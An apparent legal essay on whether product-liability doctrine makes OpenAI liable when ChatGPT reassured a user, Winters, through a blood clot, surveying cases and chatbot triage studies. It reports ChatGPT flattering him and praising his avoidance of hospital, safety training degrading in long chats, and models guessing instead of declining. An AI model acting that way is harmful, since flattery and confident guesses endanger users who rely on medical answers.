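Comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement, an official explanatory note, allows a seller to assume that people will read and heed a warning. Under the comment, a product that carries a warning and is "safe for use if it is followed" is neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous. Much of comment j concerns food allergies and drugs, where the seller often cannot remove the dangerous ingredient, so its drafters may not have been thinking of machines without guards. Manufacturers relied on it in machine cases anyway.

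Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so, and may not settle for a warning that leaves a "significant residuum" of the risk. This is because a warning may not reach users, and those it does reach may be inattentive or see little reason to follow it. If no safer design is practicable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

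Suppose a machine without a warning would injure 20 workers a year, at $500,000 each. A label reduces the number to 12, leaving $6 million of harm. A guard costing $3 million a year would prevent nearly all of that. Under comment j, the maker owes the 12 injured workers nothing, because each could have obeyed the label, but under comment l, the maker should have fitted the guard. If the label had instead prevented 18 of the 20 injuries, only $1 million of harm would remain, and the guard would cost more than it saved.

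A warning therefore still helps the maker under comment l to the extent that people follow it. A company that relies on "Check important info" would need some evidence that users check the chatbot's answers.

### The two design tests

Neither comment specifies how safe a design has to be. California jurors who apply the risk-utility test consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. For example, a chatbot that refused every medical question would never mistake a blood clot for something harmless, but it would also be no help to people who only want to understand a prescription.

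The burden of proof can decide such a case. The Third Restatement requires the injured person to prove a reasonable alternative design. But in California strict liability cases, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Winters would still want an expert to describe a workable hard stop, but OpenAI would have to justify leaving it out. He would still bear the burden of proof on his negligence claim.

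In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), which Open Casebook's *Class 9* reprints, the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Terri Soule's ankles were badly hurt when a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor beneath her feet. The court thought ordinary drivers have no settled expectation of how a car's frame should behave in such a crash, so jurors should have used the risk-utility test, with help from experts.

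Some chatbot cases could require expert testimony, while others could not. Jurors can decide without an expert whether people expect a chatbot to praise a man for staying away from hospital when he is too dizzy to walk, but they probably need one to decide how often it should recognise a blood clot from a description of a sore groin.

OpenAI's disclaimer is more useful under the consumer expectations test. If everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, the company can argue that ordinary users expect some wrong answers. Winters could reply that users expect occasional factual errors, not encouragement to ignore an emergency. Even if OpenAI won that argument, it could lose the case, because in California a design that meets consumers' expectations can still fail the risk-utility test.

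### The garbage truck and the tyre

Comment l follows a line of cases about workers hurt by dangers they could see. One of the best known is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978). Leslie Uloth, a labourer for the town of Amesbury, volunteered to replace a sick member of a garbage crew. Workers rode on a step at the back of the truck, just below a blade that swept the rubbish inward and closed against the edge of the hopper like scissors. Ten minutes into the job, Uloth started the blade, then heard the engine grow louder. He assumed the truck was leaving, jumped onto the step and lost his balance, and the blade severed his foot.

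The jury found that the makers had been careless in designing the truck but not in warning about it. The makers argued that the second finding ruled out the first, because the danger was obvious and a designer is entitled to expect people to avoid it. The court disagreed. It treated a warning as one factor in deciding whether a designer took reasonable care, and held that warnings "cannot absolve the manufacturer or designer of all responsibility". A worker may have to use the machine or lose the job, and no label prevents a stumble or a moment's forgetfulness. A designer can foresee these lapses and protect against them. Uloth had presented evidence of several changes that would have made the truck safer without much loss of efficiency.

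The makers also argued that the truck had worked as intended. The court observed that under such a rule, a company that left out safety features would escape liability, while one that added a feature that failed would have to pay. Chatbot companies could make a similar argument, since a model trained to produce plausible and agreeable text may be working as intended when it reassures someone who is seriously ill. After *Uloth*, this would not be a defence in Massachusetts. The decision remains good law there. Go Syfert's *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* lists a 2026 First Circuit ruling that cites it as authority.

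OpenAI could distinguish *Uloth* because Uloth had a second or two to reconsider, whereas Winters had weeks. The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) is harder to distinguish, because the injured man could have avoided the accident by obeying the label. According to Quimbee, Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label warning users never to do so, when the tyre exploded. But the bead, the reinforced edge that holds a tyre on its rim, was prone to break, and other manufacturers had already changed to a stronger design.

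The court chose comment l over the other comment by five votes to four. The jury could weigh the warning in the maker's favour, but the warning did not settle whether the tyre was defective. Competitors' tyres were important evidence because they showed that a safer bead was practical. Goodrich itself adopted one a year after it made the tyre that injured Martinez.

A safer alternative design can count even if competitors have not adopted it. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), a man injured by a table saw cited a device that retracts the blade when it touches flesh. His expert had shown the technology to the manufacturer in 2000, according to Iowa State University's *Osorio v. One World Techs., Inc*. The First Circuit held that the injured man had enough evidence for a jury. The chatbot equivalent would be proof that a company had tested a safeguard and then released the chatbot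 without it.

Some courts still follow the reasoning of comment j. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp.* (1999), a federal appeals court applied Maryland law to the case of a man who had removed the guards from a saw despite several warnings. He thought the guards were meant to protect fingers and clothing, and did not know that the blade could fly off without them. The court ruled that the warnings were clear enough and that the saw was not defective. A chatbot company could use that reasoning to argue that a user told not to rely on medical answers cannot complain that nobody explained why.

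*Hood* would still be a poor fit for a chatbot case. Ryobi's saw came with guards that the user removed, whereas Winters complains that OpenAI never built in the safeguards at all. Comment j also requires the product to be safe if the user follows the warning. Someone who checks a reassuring answer by waiting to see whether the pain gets worse has arguably followed the warning to "Check important info" but is still in danger.

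Despite comment l, a user who ignores a warning can still lose. Foley Hoag's *Massachusetts Appeals Court Holds Trial Court Properly Instructed Jury* describes a 2014 case from the same state that decided *Uloth*. A man's hand was injured while he oiled the chain of a road-salt spreader, after he had been drinking and had ignored the label and the safety manual. The court approved a jury instruction that his own unreasonable use could completely defeat his warranty claim.

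### Why drugs have a different rule

A drug that saves most patients may injure a few. Its maker often cannot design out the danger, as a guard might on a machine, because the same chemical causes both the harm and the benefit. Under comment k to section 402A, such an "unavoidably unsafe" product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. The comment's example is the rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but was well worth taking because the disease was fatal. A warning can therefore largely protect a drug maker from liability for a dangerous design, which comment l does not allow for machines.

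Comment k was a compromise. *Drug Design Liability* (Henderson and Twerski, 2015) recounts that members of the American Law Institute voted in 1961 against exempting drugs from strict liability, and also voted against a comment that would have done so. William Prosser, who was drafting the section, instead wrote comment k, which discusses drugs at length without quite exempting them. Courts have since drawn at least eight different standards from it.

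California adopted one of the most protective rules for drug makers in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). The plaintiffs said that DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage, had injured them before birth. The state Supreme Court held that makers of prescription drugs are not strictly liable for design defects. It feared that strict liability would discourage research, delay new drugs and raise prices beyond what some patients could pay. Drug makers remained liable for negligent design, manufacturing defects and failing to warn of risks they knew or could have known.

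Section 6(c) of the Third Restatement sets a separate, narrow test for prescription drugs and medical devices. Their design is defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew the risks and benefits would not prescribe them "for any class of patients". A drug that benefits one group therefore passes the test, even if it is unsuitable for everyone else. An ordinary product can be defective even if some people can use it safely, as with a car that expert drivers can handle but most people cannot. Henderson and Twerski justify the difference by the role of doctors, who can prescribe a drug to the few patients it helps and withhold it from the rest.

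### Could a court redesign a drug?

George Conk criticised section 6(c) in 2000, arguing that drugs should face the same test as other products. His main evidence was the contaminated blood products that gave many people with haemophilia hepatitis in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Manufacturers later learned to kill the viruses with heat, and Conk believed they could have done so earlier. But while all the available products were contaminated, a doctor would still have prescribed them as better than nothing, so on Conk's reading section 6(c) would excuse the whole industry.

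Henderson and Twerski (2001), who had drafted the section, replied in *Drug Designs Are Different*. They admitted that the section's wording was unclear but said Conk had misread it. On their reading, a reasonable doctor compares the drugs on the market, so a plaintiff can prove a defect by pointing to a safer drug that was already available, but not to one that nobody had yet brought to market.

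Henderson and Twerski also thought that Conk had misunderstood the blood cases. Contamination is a manufacturing defect, and special statutes had turned the claims into negligence cases. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that the companies should have used heat sooner, but usually lost because they could not prove that doing so was feasible. Henderson and Twerski cite a count of 12 defence wins in 13 cases.

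Their strongest argument is that a safer drug helps nobody until the FDA approves it, so a jury would have to decide whether approval would have come in time for the patient. That would mean guessing the results of human trials that typically take five years or more. In 2015 they estimated that developing a new drug costs $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

This is convincing for a new molecule, but less so for an added safety step. Henderson and Twerski themselves accepted that a court could review a way of cleaning blood more easily than a new drug, because cleaning does not require the same prolonged study of how a chemical affects the body. Conk also had a point about incentives, since Henderson and Twerski concede in their later article that patents can discourage companies from marketing better drugs and that section 6(c) does not address this.

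### The Gilead decision

The California Supreme Court took up the question of unreleased drugs on August 3, 2026. Gilead Sciences had sold an HIV drug called TDF since 2001. TDF kept people alive but could damage kidneys, bones and teeth. Gilead was also working on TAF, a related compound that seemed to fight the virus at a much lower dose. Gilead compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 patients, then stopped developing TAF in 2004. It resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

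Patients harmed by TDF alleged that Gilead had known TAF was safer and had held it back to profit from both drugs in turn. Gilead answered that the trial had not shown a meaningful improvement. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective, and some people preferred it even after TAF appeared. Their only remaining claim was that Gilead had been negligent in making them wait for TAF. The Court of Appeal let that claim proceed in January 2024.

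In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), Justice Groban reversed that ruling, writing for five of the seven judges. He held that a drug maker owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to market an allegedly safer alternative. After one small trial, a company cannot know that a new drug is safer. Any benefit to the plaintiffs would have depended on larger trials, the FDA and each patient's doctor. Groban also worried that a company that could be sued over a promising backup drug might stop testing backups, or divert money from untreatable diseases to small improvements.

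Groban had "substantial doubt" that a maker can ever be negligent towards the users of a product that has no defect, but he left the question open. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, who concurred only in the result, would have settled it. In her view, California had required proof of a defect for more than fifty years, and the majority had created needless uncertainty for every industry. Justice Leondra Kruger joined the majority but wrote separately, with two colleagues, to stress that the majority had assumed a broader duty only for the sake of argument.

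Justice Kelli Evans dissented. She thought a jury, rather than the majority, should have decided the factual question of what Gilead knew in 2004. Patients with HIV could not shop around, because Gilead controlled both drugs, which had brought in more than $100 billion. Evans also doubted that negligence suits would stifle research, citing a RAND study that found substantial benefits and costs in drug litigation but did not establish which were greater. She had a good point about the ruling's breadth, since much of Groban's reasoning would protect a company even after a large trial had proved the new drug safer. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) says that situation is formally undecided, though the firm, which represented industry groups on Gilead's side, expects plaintiffs to struggle with such claims.

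Chatbot companies will cite *Gilead* when users complain that the company was slow to release a safer model that was ready. Winters can still argue under the ruling that GPT-4o was itself defective. Groban confirmed that injured people can still point to a better design to prove a defect in the product they used, and he declined to decide what manufacturers outside the drug industry owe. Lawyers for chatbot users should avoid the concession that Gilead's patients made.

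The decision is a bigger problem for Winters's fallback claim of ordinary negligence. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can use Groban's doubts to argue that carelessness alone is not enough and that Winters must prove a defect. If ChatGPT is a service, those doubts do not apply, because they come from cases about manufacturers. OpenAI can plead both positions in the alternative, but a judge who accepts that ChatGPT is not a product should not protect OpenAI with a rule for products.

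### Federal approval as a defence

Drug and device makers can also raise preemption, a defence that machine makers usually lack. Under preemption, federal law displaces state-law claims that conflict with it. The maker of a brand-name drug can seldom use this defence against a failure-to-warn claim because, as *Wyeth v. Levine* showed, it can strengthen its own label. Makers of generic copies are much better protected.

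In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients who had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug argued that its label should have contained a stronger warning. But federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the original, so the manufacturers could not have obeyed both federal law and the state's duty to warn. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claims.

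*Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this to design. Karen Bartlett took a generic painkiller and lost much of her skin to a rare reaction. A jury awarded her $21 million. The company could not change the label, and a different molecule would have been a new drug that needed its own approval, so the Supreme Court overturned the award. It rejected the argument that the company could have obeyed both laws by leaving the market. In California, patients like Bartlett may be able to sue the brand-name manufacturer, which can be liable under *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017) for an inadequate label that generic makers had to copy.

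Chatbot makers cannot rely on *Mensing* or *Bartlett*, because no federal agency dictates ChatGPT's warnings or forbids OpenAI to retrain its model. A start-up that licenses the model may, like a generic drug manufacturer, be unable to change it, but that limit comes from a private contract, which does not displace state law.

A 1976 statute protects medical device makers by expressly barring states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. The Supreme Court held that a jury could not require a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal rules and state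 law provides a remedy for the same breach.

Most devices do not go through that review. Many are instead cleared for sale because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. The clearance process took about 20 hours on average when the Court considered it in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Clearance did not protect the maker of a pacemaker part from a design claim in that case, because the FDA had compared the part with its predecessor and had not required any particular design.

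### "Not for medical use"

These rules suggest an argument against a company that disclaims medical use and also wants the protection courts give to medical products:

1. Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment.
2. A statement that a chatbot is not for medical use is evidence that its maker has no such intention.
3. A chatbot that is not a medical device does not receive premarket approval.
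4. *Riegel* protects only devices that have that approval.

If all four are true, a statement that helps to keep a chatbot outside device regulation also helps to keep it outside *Riegel*.

The second premise is the weakest. The FDA can look beyond a disclaimer to how a company advertises and distributes its product. If a company invites users to upload medical records, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health, the agency has reason to doubt a general statement that the chatbot is not for diagnosis. The disclaimer might therefore fail to keep the chatbot unregulated. The company would still lack *Riegel*'s protection, because it would have a device on the market without approval.

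The argument is sound, but OpenAI gives up less than it may seem to by not calling ChatGPT a medical device. Even if it did, ChatGPT might qualify for a lighter form of review that doesn't provide the same protection from lawsuits. Premarket approval would also be a burden, because OpenAI changes its models often and would need further permission for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. A company could reasonably prefer to stay outside device regulation and risk jury trials.

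If the FDA never examined a chatbot's design, the company cannot ask a court to defer to the agency's judgement of it. This argument does not prove that the disclaimer is dishonest or useless, since the disclaimer may still warn some users.

### Is a chatbot more like a drug or a machine?

The special treatment of drugs depends on several facts about them, and a chatbot may share some of those facts and lack others.

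Every tablet of the antiviral drug TDF contains the same molecule, and a chemist who alters it to spare the kidneys may lose its effect on the virus. A trained model is similar in that its abilities are linked, so training it to be more cautious about chest pain may also make it refuse harmless questions about exercise. But the company that makes a chatbot also writes the instructions the model follows and can add separate checks on what users ask and what the model answers. Adding such a check is more like putting a guard on a garbage truck or heat-treating blood than creating a new molecule.

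Chatbots are also much easier to change than drugs. Gilead expected to spend about $100 million on bringing TAF to market, and took five years once it resumed work. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in May and November 2024 that differed sharply in how often they gave medical disclaimers. A hurried fix can fail or cause new errors, so a plaintiff should have to show that the proposed change would have worked. But testing a chatbot on thousands of simulated emergencies endangers no patients, so a court would have to guess less about the effects of a change than in *Gilead*.

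Drug makers' best argument against letting courts judge a drug's design is that a regulator approved it. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no approval for courts to defer to and has not gone through a long review that a jury would be repeating. A chatbot that the FDA had approved for a specific medical task would have a much stronger claim to be treated like the catheter in Riegel, at least for that task and that version.

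The most important difference between prescription drugs and ChatGPT is that nobody screens ChatGPT's users. Section 6(c) lets a dangerous drug stay on sale for the few patients it suits because doctors can keep it from everyone else. But a nurse who wants a quick reminder and a frightened man at home can ask ChatGPT the same question. Courts therefore have to consider its users as a whole, as they do with cars, and a design that suits the nurse may still be defective. Software used only by clinicians is different if they can realistically catch its mistakes.

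OpenAI's best remaining argument, drawn from *Brown*, is that chatbots give useful medical information to people who cannot easily see a doctor, and heavy liability could deprive them of it. The risk-utility test already allows for this, because jurors have to weigh what users would lose from a safer design. The argument is strong against requiring a chatbot to refuse all medical questions, but much weaker against requiring one to interrupt only when the user describes an emergency and still answer most questions. *Brown* also left drug makers liable for negligent design, so even a court that treated ChatGPT exactly like a drug would not let a warning excuse negligence in its design.

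## What a safer chatbot design would be

To win a design claim, someone like Winters has to name a specific change to the chatbot that was feasible when he used ChatGPT, would likely have prevented his injury, and would have kept ChatGPT useful to everyone else. Even where California law puts part of the burden of proof on OpenAI, jurors are unlikely to fault the design if they hear of no workable change.

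The complaint from Tech Justice Law describes many faults in ChatGPT's design but proposes few changes. It objects to the chatbot's human-like manner, flattery, stored memory and tendency to prolong conversations, and to the lack of any automatic ending in a medical crisis. Its main remedy is a "hard stop", but it doesn't specify what would trigger the stop or what the user would see next. The lawyers will have to define these details before an engineer could build and test it.

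### How often chatbots miss an emergency

An expert who proposes a safer design first needs to know how often the existing one fails. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT Health failed at triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They put each of the 60 versions to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 answers, it had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

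ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, rather than going to an emergency department, in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies. It made no such mistakes in 128 other answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

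Winters's lawyers overgeneralize when they cite the study as proof that ChatGPT Health misses over half of high-risk emergencies. The 64 answers concerned only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The lawyers also write that ChatGPT Health advised emergency care less reliably in more acute crises, but Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that pattern for a banner with a suicide helpline. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

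According to Gizmodo, OpenAI replied that the study tested immediate decisions in a controlled setting, whereas in real use both the person and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions. A retest gave this objection some support. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the models had to choose a letter, as in the original study, they advised less urgent care than required in 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to choose a letter for the reworded cases, it was 21%.

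The 50% looks worse than it is because the scale had no level for same-day care. All of the answers counted as misses told the patient to get care the same day, and most also said when to go straight to the emergency department, for example if a glucose reading was high. A doctor who reviewed a small sample of the models' answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma case was a clear emergency.

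Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they withdrew an earlier claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. Both studies ended each conversation after the first answer. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT fails real patients, but nobody has shown that the true figure is low.

A third study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), used the chatbots' ordinary websites. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, then asked them all again in new conversations. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. The scoring gave no credit for a general disclaimer attached to unsafe advice.

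| Chatbot | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, emergencies | Same clinical advice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 84.7% |

With 50 emergencies, the difference between 8% and 22% is 7 answers (4 versus 11). All three chatbots are newer than the one Winters used, so the study can't show what GPT-4o would have done. It does show that chatbots on sale at the same time differ in how often they miss an emergency.

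### Asking about danger signs first

A model that can give the right answer may still fail if the user leaves out an important fact. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. According to the revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), people who used one of three models chose the right level of care no more often than a control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when tested alone, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time. *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, from heise online, treats the study as a setback for plans to make chatbots the first point of contact with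 health services.

UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the gap to users, who left out information or misread the answers, and to the models, which gave too much weight to a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms.

A safer chatbot would ask about danger signs before reassuring anyone. When Winters mentioned tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT could have asked about swelling and shortness of breath. It could also have asked how long he had been sitting still, although it already had that information from the exchange in which it endorsed the recliner.

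Software could do this before 2025. The Ada symptom checker asks users a series of questions. In 2023, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* found that it gave unsafe triage advice for 5 of 37 emergency department patients, compared with 15 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 8 for ChatGPT 4.0. The difference between 5 and 8 could easily be chance, but the study is evidence that a company could already build software that questioned users carefully.

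Current models vary in how often they ask patients questions. In the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free answers contained a direct question to the patient, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also tried instructing models to reason like a front-line clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient. Two OpenAI models given this instruction scored 90.0% and 88.3%, the best results in the study. The researchers ran this test only once, but it suggests the change is feasible, since it required only a paragraph of text and no retraining.

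OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model, with answers written by other physicians. The panel found that the model missed fewer danger signs and less often failed to ask for context. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and good answers to sample conversations do not prove that patients come to less harm. Still, the result will make it harder for the company to argue in court that ChatGPT cannot be trained to ask for context.

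The main drawback is that users have to be patient. Someone with a pulled muscle has to answer three questions before getting advice, and some people will give up or answer carelessly.

### Training a chatbot to admit that it doesn't know

Chatbots guess partly because their developers' tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, notes that when wrong answers lose no points, a model gains by attempting every question. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, gives one point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so it should decline whenever *p* is below one half. A developer who wanted more caution about chest pain could deduct 99 points for a wrong answer in training, so that answering would beat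 declining only when the answer was more than 99% likely to be right.

Models differ widely in how often they guess on questions that they fail to answer correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its other reports that autumn gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and, in November, 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

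A lawyer could present Gemini as the safer alternative, much as Martinez's lawyers presented competitors' tyres. But Martinez's lawyers could point to the stronger bead, whereas a lawyer can't tell from a guessing rate which part of Google's training produced it. The rate also doesn't measure how many useful answers a cautious model withholds. The test covers factual knowledge, but ChatGPT's mistake with Winters was misjudging symptoms. Artificial Analysis also ran the Gemini models at a high effort setting and the other two at maximum. All four models came out more than a year after Winters's embolism.

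A comparison of models from the same company is better evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, down from 92% for its predecessor, and answered slightly more questions correctly. OpenAI had evidently reduced guessing without making the model less knowledgeable, although the rate rose again in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Experts will also argue over definitions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and that the company later revised the number, explaining that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the gap between 4.2% and 51%, so the two tests must measure different things. A plaintiff who relies on either test has to show that it is relevant to medical advice.

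### Safeguards that last through a long conversation

OpenAI made the concession that helps Winters most in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published six weeks after his embolism. The company wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. Its example was a chatbot that first refers a suicidal user to a hotline and, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", so Winters's lawyers will want documents showing when.

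OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later fix in which a separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT consults these notes when a serious concern arises, even in a new conversation. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When it tested the notes in everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference for answers with or without them. The Decoder had earlier reported that, by OpenAI's figures, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

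These are the company's own tests, and they cover self-harm and violence. OpenAI names biology and cyber security as possible extensions, but not medical emergencies. The method would still suit a case like Winters's. A note could have recorded that he had dizzy spells on June 4 and June 8 and had barely walked since. If ChatGPT had read that note alongside the question about his groin, a clot would have been a natural possibility to consider. Winters would have to prove that OpenAI could have built this by mid-2025. He can point out that ChatGPT was already saving notes about him then for another purpose.

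OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a related design, which passes sensitive conversations to a slower model that reasons for longer. This may help less with triage. In the retest's trial of clinician-style instructions, both Claude models scored slightly lower with extended reasoning than without it, mainly because they sent too many patients to urgent care.

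### Flattery and memory

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Changing what earns a high rating and testing for flattery before release should therefore make chatbots less flattering. OpenAI knew of the problem before Winters's crisis. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o and admitted, in a passage quoted in the complaint, that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The withdrawal shows that OpenAI could make GPT-4o less flattering within days. But the repair was incomplete if ChatGPT was still calling Winters brave for avoiding hospital in June.

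OpenAI reported that the later GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, the share of answers about emotional dependence that met OpenAI's standard rose from 50% to 97% after a further update. The main drawback of a safer design may be commercial, which a jury would be unlikely to count as a loss to users. The Decoder describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that counted "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors, and a chatbot that sends people back to their families and doctors is worse at competing with them.

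A less flattering chatbot might have answered differently about the people at Winters's church, but it would still have told him that the tenderness was harmless if it failed to recognise a clot. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health was also susceptible to social pressure. When relatives or friends played down the symptoms, its advice shifted in 13% of borderline answers, compared with 3% otherwise, and just over half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care.

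Winters's objection to ChatGPT's memory is harder to sustain. Memory was on by default and built a profile of him as a religious man with "complex health challenges" who tracked everything. His lawyers say that this personalization made him trust ChatGPT, and that OpenAI held extensive data about his symptoms but failed to act on it. Both complaints could be true, but they call for opposite changes. A chatbot that kept no memory from day to day would have seemed less like a confidant, but it could not have connected his groin symptoms to weeks in a recliner. Keeping the medical facts while dropping the spiritual profile would address both complaints better than limiting memory altogether.

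Limits on conversation length would restore safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on, but users would have to explain their history again and might leave something out. In August 2025, OpenAI took a milder step and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. No published test shows that these reminders prevent medical harm.

### Ending the conversation

Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to end chats automatically in medical emergencies and to refuse diagnosis or treatment in a way users cannot get around. His lawyers argue that both measures are feasible because OpenAI's software already scores messages for risk as users type them and can block a reply.

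The technology for blocking exists, but deciding when to use it is difficult. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one case described a patient who had thought about taking pills. A suicide warning banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger.

False alarms would also be common, because emergencies are rare among health questions. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of them has an emergency, and that a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly stopping 5% of everyone else. Each week it would stop about 207,000 people with emergencies and 11.5 million without one, so fewer than 2 in 100 stops would be justified.

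Ending a conversation abruptly can also be dangerous when the alarm is correct. On June 10 Winters was lying on a floor with a phone in his hand, and ending the chat would have left him there. Escalation, in which the chatbot stops its ordinary answer and urges or arranges human help, would have done more for him. ChatGPT could have told him to call 911, explained why, and repeated this whenever he tried to return to his recliner. OpenAI's August 2025 plans included one-click access to emergency services, and the company has since described notifying a contact the user has chosen. A mistaken escalation would briefly annoy the user or lead to an unnecessary trip, so OpenAI could make a detector that triggers escalation more sensitive than one that ends the conversation.

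No published study compares ending a medical conversation with escalating it. Winters's experts would have to run that test themselves.

### What users could lose

Chatbots can be very good at medicine, and a safer design has to preserve that. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft AI published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

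The difference between Microsoft's results and Bean's can be explained by how each system got its information. MAI-DxO could ask for any fact or test result and receive an accurate reply. A person at home can't run laboratory tests and may not know which symptom matters. The Microsoft study therefore doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot is safer than a doctor, but it does support designing chatbots to ask users questions rather than refuse to answer theirs.

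Refusing to give health advice also harms people, though they are unlikely to sue. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the triage study that Winters's lawyers cite, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" where access to care is limited. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* accepts that chatbots help with tasks such as explaining medical terms, suggesting possible causes of symptoms and preparing questions for an appointment. A strict ban on diagnosis would stop chatbots from suggesting causes and might make them less useful for the other tasks.

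According to Winters's complaint, several doctors largely dismissed his symptoms from 2022 onwards, and he spent many hours searching online before using ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had refused all medical questions, he might have gone back to a search engine. A jury could reasonably reject his demand for total refusal and still find that ChatGPT should have escalated on June 10.

### Later fixes and hindsight

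Most of the improvements described here came after July 2025. Whether jurors can hear about them depends on the claim and the court. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make a product safer. But in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict liability. The maker of an off-road vehicle had replaced an aluminium gearbox housing with an iron one after the accident, and the jury could hear about the change. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk further lawsuits by leaving a defect in place.

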